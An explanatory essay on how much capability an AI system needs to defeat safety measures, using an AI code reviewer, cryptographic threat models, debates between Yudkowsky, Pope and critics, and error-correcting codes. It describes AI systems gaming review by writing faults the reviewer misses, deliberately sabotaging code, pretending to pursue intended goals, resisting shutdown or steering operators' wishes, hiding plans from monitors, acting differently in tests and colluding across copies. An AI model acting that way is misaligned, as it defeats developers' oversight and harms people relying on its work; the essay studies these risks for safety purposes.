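# How much capability an AI system needs to defeat safety measures built against it

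## What it means for an AI system to defeat a safety measure

A safety measure is anything developers use to prevent, detect or limit harmful behaviour by an AI system, including the training that shapes the system, tests before release, software that monitors it in use, and limits on what it can access. Some failures are ordinary errors that a measure misses. In other cases, a measure that handles errors well stops working because the system has become capable enough to get past it and has some reason to do so. How capable a system must be to do this is partly a question about security, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from cryptography, where researchers have long had to say how strong a defence is and against whom.

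### An automated code reviewer

Coding assistants produce software faster than people can read it, so OpenAI has a second AI system check every internal pull request (a proposed change to shared code). OpenAI's stated reason is that "we cannot assume that code-generating systems are trustworthy or correct". The reviewer and the code writer are the same model, Codex. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that over 80% of developers' reactions to the reviews were positive, and that the reviewer did much better with access to all the code than with only the changed lines.

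A serious fault might get past this reviewer and into a working product because the code writer happened to make a kind of mistake that the reviewer misses. This is a *chance failure*, a fault that does not depend on anyone or anything looking for a weakness. Every reviewer lets some of these through, because one set to flag every conceivable fault would overwhelm its users with false alarms. The developer can estimate how often this happens by sampling ordinary code and counting the faults the reviewer misses.

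The developer may instead have trained the code writer by rewarding it whenever a change passed review. Over many rounds of training, habits that lead to approval become more common. Both good code and bad code that looks right pass review, so the system ends up producing more of the faults that the reviewer cannot see, even though it has no aim concerning the reviewer. This is *failure under optimisation*, in which a system searching for ways to reach its goal gets past a measure without aiming to defeat it. Trębacz lists a similar problem, models gaming the checks, as a risk of automated review. Anthropic, another leading developer, reported in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview sometimes takes concerning actions to get around obstacles to finishing a task.

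The remaining possibility is *deliberate subversion*, in which a system acts in order to defeat a measure. Here the code writer is trying to get the fault into the product, for whatever reason, and writes it in a form that the reviewer will approve. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues have reported AI agents covertly changing code in simulations.

The faulty line might be identical in all three cases, so nobody could tell from the line alone how it got there. As the code writer improves, chance failures should become rarer, because a better programmer makes fewer slips. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a long statement of the safety strategy at the AI company Google DeepMind, therefore lists more capable systems as a major remedy for mistakes. Failure under optimisation and deliberate subversion should become more common, if their rates change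 at all, because a better search finds more of the reviewer's blind spots and a better saboteur uses them more reliably. So a developer who has measured only the rate of chance failures, and found it low and falling, has learnt little about what a stronger system could get past the same reviewer.

Schneier (2008) made a similar point about engineers in general in *The Security Mindset*, writing that they think about how to make things work, while security requires thinking about how to make them fail. Several readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. One reader, Pat Cahalan, answered that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as lightning striking a power line, whereas security specialists have to consider somebody gaming the system. But Cahalan also thought that unintelligent failures are often so much more common that it is better to listen to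 the engineer. The same may well be true of code review, where accidental mistakes presumably far outnumber sabotage.

### Saying what a measure withstands

Whether an AI system is capable enough to defeat code review depends on the reviewer, what the system can see of it, how many tries the system gets, and what success rate counts as defeat. If a reviewer misses 1% of deliberately planted faults, a system with one try has a 1% chance of success. If the same system gets a hundred independent tries against the same reviewer, with no penalty for being caught, its chance of succeeding at least once rises to 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. If the developer withdraws the system the first time it is caught, the chance falls back to 1%.

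An attacker's access also matters, and cryptographers classify attackers by it. Purdue University's *Computational Approach to Cryptography* (2012), a set of lecture slides, begins with an attacker who has only some encrypted messages. An attacker with more access also has the originals of a few of them, and one with the most access can choose messages and have them encrypted or decrypted. Similarly, a code-writing system could learn only whether its changes were accepted, or it could read the reviewer's comments, or submit trial changes and see which ones are accepted.

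A *threat model* is a written statement of what an adversary wants, knows and can do, where an adversary is any party that chooses its actions to make a defence fail. Figures from everyday use can't replace a threat model. For example, OpenAI has a tool that decides whether coding agents may take actions outside their restricted workspace. In a sample of internal work from March 2026, the tool approved 99.1% of the actions referred to it. OpenAI treats that figure as a measure of convenience. To measure safety, it builds artificial cases around particular threat models, because dangerous situations are too rare in ordinary traffic.

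Cryptographers include the threat model in the security claim. Purdue University defines a scheme as secure for a given task if no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break. In the concrete version, known as computational security, a scheme is (*t*, *ε*)-secure if every adversary running for time at most *t* succeeds with probability at most *ε*. Lecture slides from the Indian Institute of Science give the example of a cipher that nobody can break with probability better than 2<sup>−80</sup> in 200 years on the fastest supercomputer, although it is breakable in theory.

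The numbers come from the key, the secret string of zeros and ones that locks and unlocks a message. A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values. An attacker with no better method than guessing, who tries *t* of them, hits the right one with probability *t*/2<sup>*n*</sup>. Purdue University's example has a 128-bit key and 2<sup>60</sup> guesses, about four for every second since the Big Bang by the slides' own reckoning. The chance of success is then

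2<sup>60</sup> / 2<sup>128</sup> = 2<sup>−68</sup>,

or roughly 3 in a billion trillion. Against this attacker, key length measures the work that an attack needs, and each extra bit doubles it. Someone with a thousand times more computing power gains only about ten bits, which moves the chance of success from 2<sup>−68</sup> to about 2<sup>−58</sup>. That is why a cipher can stay safe against adversaries far richer than its designer.

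Unlike in cryptography, there is no accepted unit for the work of fooling the code reviewer, and no proof that a slightly larger reviewer would be enormously harder to fool. Even in cryptography the guarantee is conditional. The proofs assume that some mathematical problem is hard, and they apply only if the security definition matches what real attackers can do. For example, an attacker who can measure how much power a chip draws while it decrypts may have an advantage that the threat model left out.

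A key's length is also only an indirect measure of its strength. In *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Barker and Barker (2025) explain that a strength of *s* bits has traditionally meant that an attack takes about 2<sup>*s*</sup> operations. The standard cipher AES reaches a strength of 128 bits with a 128-bit key. RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, needs a 3,072-bit key for the same strength, because attackers have much faster methods against it than trying every key. These estimates also assume that people generate and handle keys by the rules, and Barker and Barker note that they often do not.

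The standard assumption in a threat model is that the adversary knows everything about the system except the key, so security must rest on the key alone. This is the modern form of a rule that *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) traces to 1883, when the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One of them was that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system". Any secret is a potential source of breakage, so a designer should rely on few secrets and choose ones that are easy to replace, such as keys, because a design is usually hard to replace.

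Kerckhoffs's rule is hard to apply to the code reviewer. Since the writer and reviewer are the same model, the developer can hardly assume that the writer doesn't know how the reviewer judges code. There is also no obvious key, meaning something small and replaceable that the developer could keep secret while everything else became known. Randomly choosing which changes a human engineer also reads would come closer to providing one, because the writer could know the whole procedure and still not know whether its own change had been chosen. Shah and colleagues adopt part of the rule in describing tests of safeguards against malicious users. They say the testers might get full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for the greater effort that a real attacker might invest.

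### Attempts and successes

A threat model concerns what happens when an adversary tries. How often one tries is a separate matter, and risk assessors estimate it separately. The method in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) combines the likelihood that someone starts an attack with the likelihood that the attack then does harm. FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, a commentary on that guide, takes the case of a website: how often will attackers try to knock it offline, and how often will such an attack cause downtime? For an AI system the same split gives

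chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds.

If a system attempts sabotage in 1 task out of 1,000, and 1 attempt in 10 succeeds, the chance of harm per task is 1 in 10,000. If the system becomes more capable and half its attempts succeed, the chance rises to 1 in 2,000. If instead its ability stays the same but better training makes attempts a hundred times rarer, the chance falls to 1 in a million. Capability mainly affects how often attempts succeed. How often the system makes them depends on its goals, and tests of ability provide little evidence about those, which is why Anthropic (2025) weighs evidence about a model's abilities separately from evidence about its goals. When the success rate is close to zero, the number of attempts hardly matters. Shah and colleagues call this an inability argument, the claim that a system could not cause severe harm even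 if it were trying, and they warned in 2025 that it might soon stop applying.

Multiplying these factors is easy to misuse, partly because they can depend on each other. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI code writer whose reward depends on how many of its pull requests the developer deploys, and which learns to take shortcuts when human reviewers are unlikely to notice. Its attempts are therefore concentrated where they are likely to succeed. A system that became better at judging its chances might make fewer attempts but do more harm.

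It also matters whether the "1 in 1,000" is the chance of an attempt on each task or the chance that the system has a harmful aim at all. If each task carries an independent chance, a million tasks will produce about 1,000 attempts, of which about 100 succeed and 900 fail, so the developer would probably see trouble early. If the figure is instead the chance of a harmful aim, and a system with that aim acts on it at every opportunity, the developer will most likely never see an attempt. But a system that does have the aim will keep trying, and unless somebody stops it, it is almost sure to succeed eventually. The overall chance of harm in this second case is therefore close to 1 in 1,000, ten times the figure that the simple product gave.

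### General and specific ability

So far "capability" has meant a single quantity, which is a simplification. Cryptographers have had the same problem. Barker and Barker write that advances in attacks and the prospect of quantum computers have cast doubt on using one number for the strength of very different algorithms. A quantum computer would break RSA with few resources compared with those needed to search the keys of a 128-bit cipher such as AES, so an attacker who had one would be much more dangerous to RSA than to AES. NIST's newer security categories therefore specify the resources an attacker presumably lacks. The lowest covers attackers without the resources to search the keys of a 128-bit cipher.

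An AI system might write excellent code and still be poor at predicting what a reviewer will overlook, or at keeping a plan out of the reasoning that its overseers can read. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company's risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, has separate headings for opaque reasoning, secret keeping and "careful and decisive action". These skills may well rise with general ability, but how closely they do has to be measured and can't be inferred from a high score on a programming test. The kind of harm also matters. In its 2025 assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found strong reassurance against harms that would require long, reliable work while evading detection, and less reassurance against harms that a single action could cause.

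### Misuse, misalignment and mistakes

Shah and colleagues sort the risks of AI by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because they think intent determines which defences will help. In *misuse*, the adversary is a user who instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In *misalignment*, the adversary is the system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. *Mistakes* have no adversary. For example, a system that runs a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. *Structural risks* are harms that arise between many people, organisations and systems, with no single party at fault. Shah and colleagues add that these four categories overlap and do not cover every risk.

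Under this scheme, chance failures of the code reviewer are mistakes, and deliberate subversion by the code writer is misalignment. Failure under optimisation is harder to classify because it depends on the meaning of "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues read very broadly. They count harm as misalignment if it comes from what they call intrinsic reasons, which are factors in the system or its training that the system could in principle predict and its designers would not endorse. Their examples include a lending system that is biased against minority applicants. By contrast, if a system jokes about death to a user without having been told that the user is at a funeral, that is a mistake. A coding habit therefore looks like misalignment if training rewarded it because the reviewer could not see the fault, even if the system has no plan concerning the reviewer.

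This classification has some merit, even though it puts some systems that are not opposing anyone under the heading "the AI is an adversary". Shah and colleagues imagine a code-writing system that begins by taking shortcuts. As its developers come to trust it, they give it more permissions and less oversight, and it ends up working to escape review altogether. Its goal of getting pull requests deployed stays the same throughout, but a failure under optimisation becomes deliberate subversion because the system's opportunities grow.

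Shah and colleagues consider ordinary safety engineering enough to handle mistakes: testing, release in stages, and automatic checks on each action before it takes effect. They also expect defences built to withstand an adversary to be sufficient against mistakes. That seems right for many measures but not all, since a cipher that defeats every eavesdropper cannot recover a file lost to a disk fault. For misalignment, they recommend that developers treat the system much as a company treats an employee it cannot trust, with limited access, logging and monitoring, though it is disputed whether an AI system belongs in that role.

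## Arguments over whether an AI system should be treated as an adversary

The best-known case for treating AI design as a security problem comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky thinks that designing a very capable AI system strains the designer much as cryptography does, and that a developer who has to outwit such a system has already made the important mistake. The first claim is controversial, but one of his sharpest critics agrees with the second.

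### Why a strong search is like an opponent

Yudkowsky wrote MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) as a dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist, and it contains a small calculation. A program takes one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits, so there are 2<sup>8000</sup> possible inputs, roughly 10<sup>2400</sup>. Suppose that 10<sup>100</sup> of these make the program misbehave. The chance that a random input is a bad one is then about

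10<sup>100</sup> / 10<sup>2400</sup> = 10<sup>−2300</sup>,

and a computer that tried a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe. Somebody who understands the program may be able to work one out directly. The philanthropist takes the moral to be that adversaries can be cleverer than programmers. That is almost right, the security professional answers, but the optimisation matters more than the adversary. Any process that selects strongly for some outcome can push a program into states that its designer never considered, whether or not the process has anything against the designer.

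Yudkowsky's Arbital article *AI safety mindset* discusses a goal suggested by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that a system trying to compress its sensory data would take up science and art, since both reveal patterns. Yudkowsky argues that a system that searched hard for the best score would instead build devices that encrypt endless strings of zeros, so that the data look like noise, and then reveal the key, which lets the data compress to almost nothing. The system would do this without anyone opposing Schmidhuber, because his goal has a maximum that he had not looked for. Choosing a goal means claiming that no unwanted outcome scores higher than the intended one, which is a claim about every possible outcome. Yudkowsky compares this to cryptography, where a design must withstand every attack within the opponent's reach, unlike bridge building, where it is enough to find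 one design that stands up.

Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) uses the example of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One such number exceeds 4 about 3 times in 100,000. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which also counts numbers below −4.) The largest of 100,000 such numbers exceeds 4 about 96% of the time, and the largest of a million practically always does.

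Strong search also magnifies small errors in the goal, so an error that is harmless at one level of capability can be decisive at another, even when the system is not an adversary. Suppose a program draws numbers evenly from between 0 and 1 and keeps whichever is furthest from 0.499. There is slightly more room above the target than below it, so the number it keeps is more likely to be above. The chance of this is about 51% with ten numbers, 82% with 500, and over 99.99% with 5,000. If the target were 0.501, the number would be equally likely to fall below it instead. A developer who tried both targets would therefore notice almost no difference with ten numbers but get opposite results with 5,000.

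This applies to AI only to the extent that real systems search their options in a similar way, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. A system that ruthlessly pursued a written goal would keep breaking common-sense rules, and it would probably be useless long before it was dangerous. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to build systems that pick up unstated rules and stay uncertain about what people want. Extreme outcomes are good under only a few of the goals that people might have, so an uncertain system would tend to avoid them. This argument is reasonable for systems that might cause extreme outcomes, but it is less reassuring for an AI code writer whose training rewards it for passing review, because that system could cause trouble just by writing code with problems the reviewer tends to miss.

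### An attack needs a flaw

The security professional in the dialogue also says that if a program has no way to misbehave at all, it does not matter that the defender has an IQ of 140 and the enemy 160. As MIRI puts it, "it's not an arm-wrestling contest". This complicates the idea of a system becoming "smart enough" to defeat a safety measure. An attack requires a flaw and someone able to find and use it, so greater intelligence helps only if a flaw exists.

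Garrabrant's essay *Optimization Amplifies* contains an example, apparently unintended, of a problem that more capability may not solve. Written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5, the number 82,000 consists entirely of 0s and 1s. When Garrabrant wrote, nobody knew of a number above 1 for which this is true in every base from 2 to 6. People had checked numbers of up to 2,000 digits, and a rough calculation of the odds suggests that there is none. A reader complained that the example made the opposite point from the one Garrabrant wanted, because if no such number exists, building a superintelligence will not change that.

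A defence can also have a flaw that takes very little ability to exploit. In a story by Yudkowsky on Arbital, a builder proves mathematically that a password program can answer only "Yep" or "Nope", then puts the computer in a fortress and picks a random 20-character password. If each character is one of the 95 that a standard keyboard can print, there are 95<sup>20</sup> possible passwords, or about 4 × 10<sup>39</sup>. But the program checks the guess one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to answer when more of the guess is right. An attacker who times the answers can work out the password one character at a time, in at most 20 × 95 = 1,900 guesses, each repeated often enough to measure the delay. The builder's proof was correct, but it covered only the content of the answers, and the program leaked the password through their timing.

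An attacker can defeat a safety measure without being cleverer than its builder if it knows a standard technique that the builder did not. The ability an AI system needs therefore depends on the flaws in each measure, and no single threshold applies to all of them. Leaving a system no way to misbehave is very hard, because it could also exploit the hardware and the people who read its output.

It also follows that removing a flaw is worth more than guarding it cleverly. In the dialogue's example, a merely careful programmer encrypts a file of passwords and hides the key, and perhaps encrypts the key too. The security professional would store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that nobody can practically turn back into the original, so a thief who reads the file gains little. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds less protection than it seems to. If seven locks each independently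 stopped nine attackers in ten, one attacker in ten million would get through, but if a single fault lets an attacker read the whole disk, the number is closer to one in ten.

*Security Mindset* is an essay by someone who had tested companies' defences for more than twenty years. One organisation had the same kind of flaw in its web pages every year, because its programmers kept writing filters for the last attack reported to them and never changed how the pages handled text. The writer eventually found ways to rule out about 80% of the kinds of flaw in web applications for good, often by taking a dangerous function away from programmers, but doubted that many AI researchers would accept such limits. Where developers can only find and fix flaws one by one, a slightly better searcher may find the flaws their testers missed.

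### Avoiding the contest

The security expert Bruce Schneier distinguished cryptography that stops your kid sister from reading your files from cryptography that stops major governments. Yudkowsky adds a third kind of security, which stops a superintelligence from achieving its goals. In a contest between humans, a defender can, with great effort, force a government to give up attacking over the internet and instead pay somebody to break into a flat. But if the difference in ability is more like that between a mouse and a human, Yudkowsky thinks the third kind of security is unobtainable, and that anyone who somehow had it would have great difficulty knowing it.

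Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* proposes designing AI systems so that they never come into conflict with their human operators. Under this principle, a developer whose system has an off-switch should first consider how to make the system want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard it. If a system is not ready to use the internet, the developer should build one that would not use it even when connected, and then leave it disconnected anyway. Yudkowsky compares the disconnection to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build in case the core melts down, even though they don't expect it to.

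Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways to keep an AI system safe. Developers direct a system when they get it to want the right things in some area. They limit it when they keep it from thinking or acting in areas where its goals may be wrong, and they oppose it when they try to stop it from succeeding at something harmful. On this view, monitoring and code review are fallbacks because they mostly oppose the system.

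Nobody knows how to follow the principle reliably. A system with the goal of fetching coffee cannot do so once somebody has switched it off, which gives it a reason to prevent that. If the developer also gives it the goal of keeping the switch, it may still try to stop anyone from pressing it. If the developer gives it the goal of shutting down whenever the operators wish, it may try to influence what they wish. Yudkowsky calls this a major open problem. Without a solution, developers have to rely on fallback measures, so it matters a great deal how capable a system must be to defeat them.

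Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* describes a test in which the developer imagines that the system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it likes. If it would then do serious harm, the developer should treat that as a bug, even if the system currently has no means of doing it. Yudkowsky writes that NASA's engineers would fix a fault that blew up a rocket whenever four planets lined up, even if they expected no such alignment for a century. Under the test, a system's inability to do harm cannot be the main reason for trusting it, since the developer's estimate of its ability may be wrong or soon out of date. For example, operators who plan to watch for sudden gains in capability and press a pause button are assuming that no gain will be too fast for them to react. Yudkowsky would instead have the system detect the gain and suspend itself until somebody approves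 the use of the new ability.

A critic in the comments questioned whether a system with many interacting parts must stay safe even if one part becomes all-knowing and the others do not. The critic thought this requirement ambitious and perhaps unnecessary, because large differences in ability were unlikely to arise unnoticed and one could say fairly precisely how small the differences had to be. Yudkowsky answered that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead of another, and then limit that part or shut down.

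The two positions are closer than they look. A device that stops a system when one part gets "too far" ahead still depends on the capability gap, because its designers must set a numerical limit on that gap and measure ability in a way that a capable part cannot falsify. The omnipotence test is useful for exposing a hidden assumption about what a system cannot do, but nobody can actually run it, because a developer would have to know the system's goals to tell whether it passes, and finding out those goals is the hard part.

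### Bad goals and hostile systems

A critic in the comments on Arbital's *AI safety mindset* accused Yudkowsky of conflating two worries. The first is that a developer optimises a system for some target X, gets X, and is unhappy with it. The second is that the developer optimises for X but gets a system that pursues something else, Y, which happened to go along with X during training. In code review, the first worry is that the code writer gets its changes approved by exploiting whatever the reviewer misses. The second is that it has acquired a goal of its own and passes review as a means to that goal. The critic found it sensible to assume that a system built to maximise something might maximise it very well, but much more speculative to assume that any impressive feat of training might produce a malicious superintelligence. The critic also thought that Yudkowsky had asserted, without defending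 it, that this resembled working against an intelligent adversary.

Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that safe AI is hard for some of the same reasons as cryptography. If a system pursues X, the goal its designer aimed for, a designer who tries to foresee unwanted ways of maximizing X is competing with the system's own search. A system that meets a new prohibition will tend to move to the nearest strategy that the prohibition does not cover. He thinks that a system will by default end up with a different goal, Y. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans have no explicit drive to do so and need technical training even to understand the idea. The similarity to cryptography is that an advanced system pursuing Y may pretend to pursue X. A developer who has removed every difference they noticed between X and Y therefore cannot conclude that none remain, just as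 a programmer who has fixed every known security hole cannot conclude that a program is secure.

The point about pretence is a good one, but evolution is weak evidence for it. Evolution shows that strong selection for one thing can produce minds that want another, but a single case can't show how often this happens. It also isn't an example of subversion, because people who use contraception aren't hiding anything from natural selection. The critic's distinction between a badly chosen goal and pretence therefore holds. It matters for defence because a developer can look for ordinary signs of a badly chosen goal, but has to expect that a system that is pretending will hide them.

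The same critic distinguished two kinds of defect in proposed ways of controlling AI. Some are plainly practical, such as making systems a hundred times as expensive, while others look troubling only to somebody thinking like a security expert. Researchers who spend their time on the second kind may fail because of the first. The critic preferred to find workable approaches first and become more conservative later, and suggested that this would also have been right in the early days of cryptography. In his articles, Yudkowsky accepts that the burden of caution matters up to a point. He demands NASA's standards for a nuclear reactor or an advanced AI system, but not for a word processor. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. If dangerous capability arrives gradually, developers have time to tighten their standards. The critic thought the arguments for tightening them immediately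 relied on forecasts of very fast progress, which seemed implausible.

### Does training think back?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who in 2023 put the chance of AI catastrophe at around 5%, rejects the analogy with computer security for a more basic reason. In computer security, a defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work. Pope argues that training has no such opponent. If a technique gives an AI system good values 99% of the time, training will not adapt to make it fail the next time. People do attack chatbots with carefully written prompts, but in those cases the user is the adversary.

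Pope also doubts that good values require resistance to every possible attack. Enough pain or exhaustion would make almost any human act badly, but nobody concludes that all humans have bad values. To Pope, the important question is whether a person or an AI system tries to avoid situations that would corrupt it. Pope adds that parents would be making a terrible mistake if they raised their children by the methods of computer security.

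Pope concedes that a misaligned AI system would reason about how to defeat the measures used against it, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. Pope wants developers to avoid creating hostile intelligences, and points out that Yudkowsky shares this goal but thinks it is much harder to achieve.

The 99% in Pope's argument could mean that 99 training runs in 100 produce a good system. The developer then runs a 1% risk of producing a bad one. That risk does not grow just because the system is in use, although every copy of a bad system will be bad. The 99% could instead mean that a system behaves well in 99% of situations, and then how often it fails depends on what selects the situations. Pope's claim is also about a technique that the training process does not act on. If the AI code reviewer's approval is the reward, training does act on the reviewer, and a 99% success rate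 can fall much as it would under attack.

Pope's opponents have answered along similar lines. One argued that training searches through possible programs for one that scores well on the developers' data and scoring rule. The search is neutral but might find a hostile program, so on this view developers need to consider that possibility before choosing the data and scoring rule. The argument assumes that most choices lead to misaligned systems, which neither side can settle by analysing the word "adversary". Pope rejects this assumption, citing evidence that models first trained on large amounts of text tend to generalise from limited instructions in the way people intended.

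*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* replies that training can be adversarial even if the system has no hostile goals and nobody means any harm. Every plan for safe training rests on assumptions, for instance that learning to predict text will not also teach long-term planning. A learning system is built to find out what is true, so if an assumption is false, a stronger learner is more likely to discover this, or something that follows from it. The developer would then be better off with a weaker learner, and the essay counts that conflict as adversarial. One of its examples is an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected populations of insects for small numbers of adults. One might have hoped for restrained breeding, and some populations did become less fertile, while others took longer to develop, but some ate more of their eggs and young.

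A commenter objected that a false assumption can do harm without the system learning anything, as in a badly designed nuclear reactor, and that a system might notice a false assumption and do nothing about it. The author replied that the assumptions in question are about the learning system itself. This answers the objection only partly at best, because a system can learn that a safety measure is weak without wanting to defeat it. The essay does give developers a good reason to ask which of their assumptions would fail if the system were much more capable. It also describes how training could teach a system to deceive them. Suppose developers reward a system for the programs it writes and penalise every vulnerability they find. They would give full reward to a program whose vulnerabilities they cannot detect, and so reinforce the habit of writing such flaws. A system could learn this without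 any aim concerning its developers, as in other failures under optimisation. Whether it would also hide things from them on purpose depends on its goals, which the argument does not establish.

### Asking about losses before intent

Safety engineers have their own reasons for playing down the adversary. William Young and Nancy Leveson observe that safety experts try to prevent unintended losses and security experts try to prevent intended ones, although the losses are often the same. A nuclear plant, for example, should not release radioactivity, whatever the cause. They propose that engineers first list the losses they cannot accept, then map the controls meant to keep the plant or software within safe limits. For each control, the engineers consider what happens if a command is given when it is dangerous, is not given when it is needed, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or too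 short a time. They consider attackers only in the last step, as one more possible cause of these failures.

One of their examples is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged industrial centrifuges. The automatic controller had the wrong value for the centrifuges' speed, so it sped them up when they were already at their maximum. A broken sensor could have caused the same error. Leveson (2020) later proposed a single definition that covers both safety and security, and stressed that neither is the same as reliability, because an accident can happen even when every component works as specified.

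This advice transfers well to AI. Requiring human approval before any change to a payment system goes live helps against slips, habits that training has rewarded, and sabotage, and the developer need not decide in advance which of them to expect. It also avoids a long argument about what a model "really wants". But intent still matters when deciding how strong the approval step has to be. An adversary can wait until the operators are busy, or produce exactly the reading that will reassure them, which a broken sensor does not do. A developer can use Young and Leveson's method to identify what to protect, but still has to test the protection against somebody who is trying to get past it.

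### The insider that can be copied

The usual comparison for an AI system treated as an adversary is an untrustworthy employee, as in the advice of Shah and colleagues. In some ways, an AI system is much easier to guard against. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model an apparently unsupervised chance to misbehave and observe the results, which a bank could not do with a suspected clerk. The developer can also examine the model's internal workings, retrain it, or go back to an earlier version.

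Repeated testing helps only if the system behaves in tests as it does in use. A system that can tell tests from use may behave well whenever it is tested, and one that misbehaves only in response to a rare signal may never encounter that signal in a test. Inspection has a similar weakness. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* argues that small improvements in transparency do not necessarily improve security. If overseers can read 90% of what goes on inside a system, a plan may still fit into the other 10%.

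In other respects, an employee is easier to guard against than an AI system. A burglar first has to get in, and a new employee has to learn how the company works. A coding system already has access to the code as part of its job, and it may have written some of the software that monitors it. Copying also helps both the system and the people guarding against it. All copies of a model start with the same skills and tendencies, so the others can probably exploit any weakness that one copy can, and a fault in the model's goals would be present in every copy.

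In a podcast interview, Filan and Christiano (2021) discuss a future in which people have delegated much of their thinking to AI systems that turn out to have different goals. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks events would then most likely follow the goals of "the systems who greatly outnumber us". Dismissing the systems would be difficult because there might be no comparably efficient way to get the work done, just as a company that can usually survive losing one bad employee might not survive dismissing nearly everyone at once.

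Courts, auditors and rival firms offer a more hopeful comparison. They keep people honest tolerably well without any deep theory of the human mind, and perhaps a mixture of people and AI systems could keep one another honest in the same way. But these institutions have always worked among people of broadly similar ability, and they benefit because a conspirator has to recruit others, any of whom may talk. Yudkowsky suspects that very capable AI systems would find ways to cooperate, and complains on Arbital that people who propose to set such systems against each other seldom think through how the systems might defeat the scheme. Developers can test whether present-day models would cooperate in this way.

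### Deciding without knowing

In practice, the question of whether developers should treat an AI system as an adversary is often about which test to run rather than what the system is. A developer can ask a team to plant faults in code, and measure how many get past the reviewer, without believing that the code writer is hostile. Pope's argument gives no reason to skip that test, and neither does Yudkowsky's, since he wants fallbacks as well as good goals. They would disagree about how much to spend on the test and how much a good result should reassure developers.

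Argument can justify running the test but cannot establish its result. A code writer of a given skill might get one planted fault in ten past the reviewer, or one in ten million, depending on flaws that nobody has yet found. Argument also cannot establish how often training produces a system that would look for those flaws.

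## What mathematics says about chance faults and deliberate attacks

For a few simple problems, mathematicians can calculate how many more resources a defence needs when an opponent chooses the faults than when they occur by chance. These problems are not about AI, but they are much better defined than code review because the theorems specify what counts as a fault, how many there may be, and what the opponent knows. The extra resources needed range from none to more than any defender can supply, depending heavily on what the opponent can see and compute.

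### Noisy messages

Suppose a sender transmits a message as zeros and ones over a line that flips some of them. An error-correcting code adds redundant bits so that the receiver can work out the message. The *rate* of a code is the number of message bits divided by the number of bits sent, so a lower rate means the defence uses more redundant bits for each message bit.

The simplest code sends each bit three times, and the receiver takes the majority. If each transmitted bit flips independently with probability 10%, the receiver gets a given message bit wrong when at least two of its three copies flip. The probability of this is

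3 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 0.028.

Chance therefore spoils about 28 bits of a 1,000-bit message sent as 3,000 bits. An opponent who may flip the same number of transmitted bits, 300, can flip them in pairs and spoil 150 message bits. If the opponent cares about only one message bit, perhaps the one that means "approved", two flips are certain to spoil it.

Better codes protect long blocks of bits together. In 1948 Claude Shannon found the exact limit on their rate when the flips are random. The limit depends on the entropy function

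H(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*),

which measures, in bits, the uncertainty about an event of probability *p*. It is 0 when the event is impossible and 1 when it is as likely as not. If noise flips about a fraction *p* of *n* bits, there are roughly 2<sup>*n*H(*p*)</sup> likely patterns of flips. A receiver who recovers the message also learns which bits flipped. About *n*H(*p*) bits' worth of what arrives therefore goes into identifying the noise, which leaves *n*(1 − H(*p*)) for the message. Shannon proved that suitable codes can get as close as one likes to the rate 1 − H(*p*), with a chance of failure that shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer. For 10% flips the limit is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531, so a message of 1,000 bits takes about 1,883 transmitted bits.

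In Richard Hamming's 1950 model, an opponent picks which bits to flip. The strings that the sender may transmit are called codewords. If two codewords differ in 100 places, an opponent can flip 50 of those places in one of them, and the receiver can't tell which of the two the sender chose. A code that withstands every choice of *pn* flips therefore needs any two codewords to differ in more than 2*pn* places. Random noise could also produce a string halfway between two codewords, but it is so unlikely to hit the right places that a good code can include some close pairs. Alrabiah and Guruswami (2026), in *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels*, stress that the standards for random and chosen errors are not interchangeable, because a few rare error patterns may defeat a code that the same number of random errors would hardly ever defeat.

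The standard guarantee against chosen flips, the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, comes from building a code one codeword at a time. We pick any string as the first codeword and cross out every string within 2*pn* places of it, then pick another from those that remain, and repeat until none are left. Each choice crosses out at most about 2<sup>*n*H(2*p*)</sup> of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings, so the procedure yields at least about 2<sup>*n*(1 − H(2*p*))</sup> codewords, a rate of 1 − H(2*p*). For 10% flips this is 1 − H(0.2) = 0.278, and the 1,000-bit message now takes about 3,596 transmitted bits.

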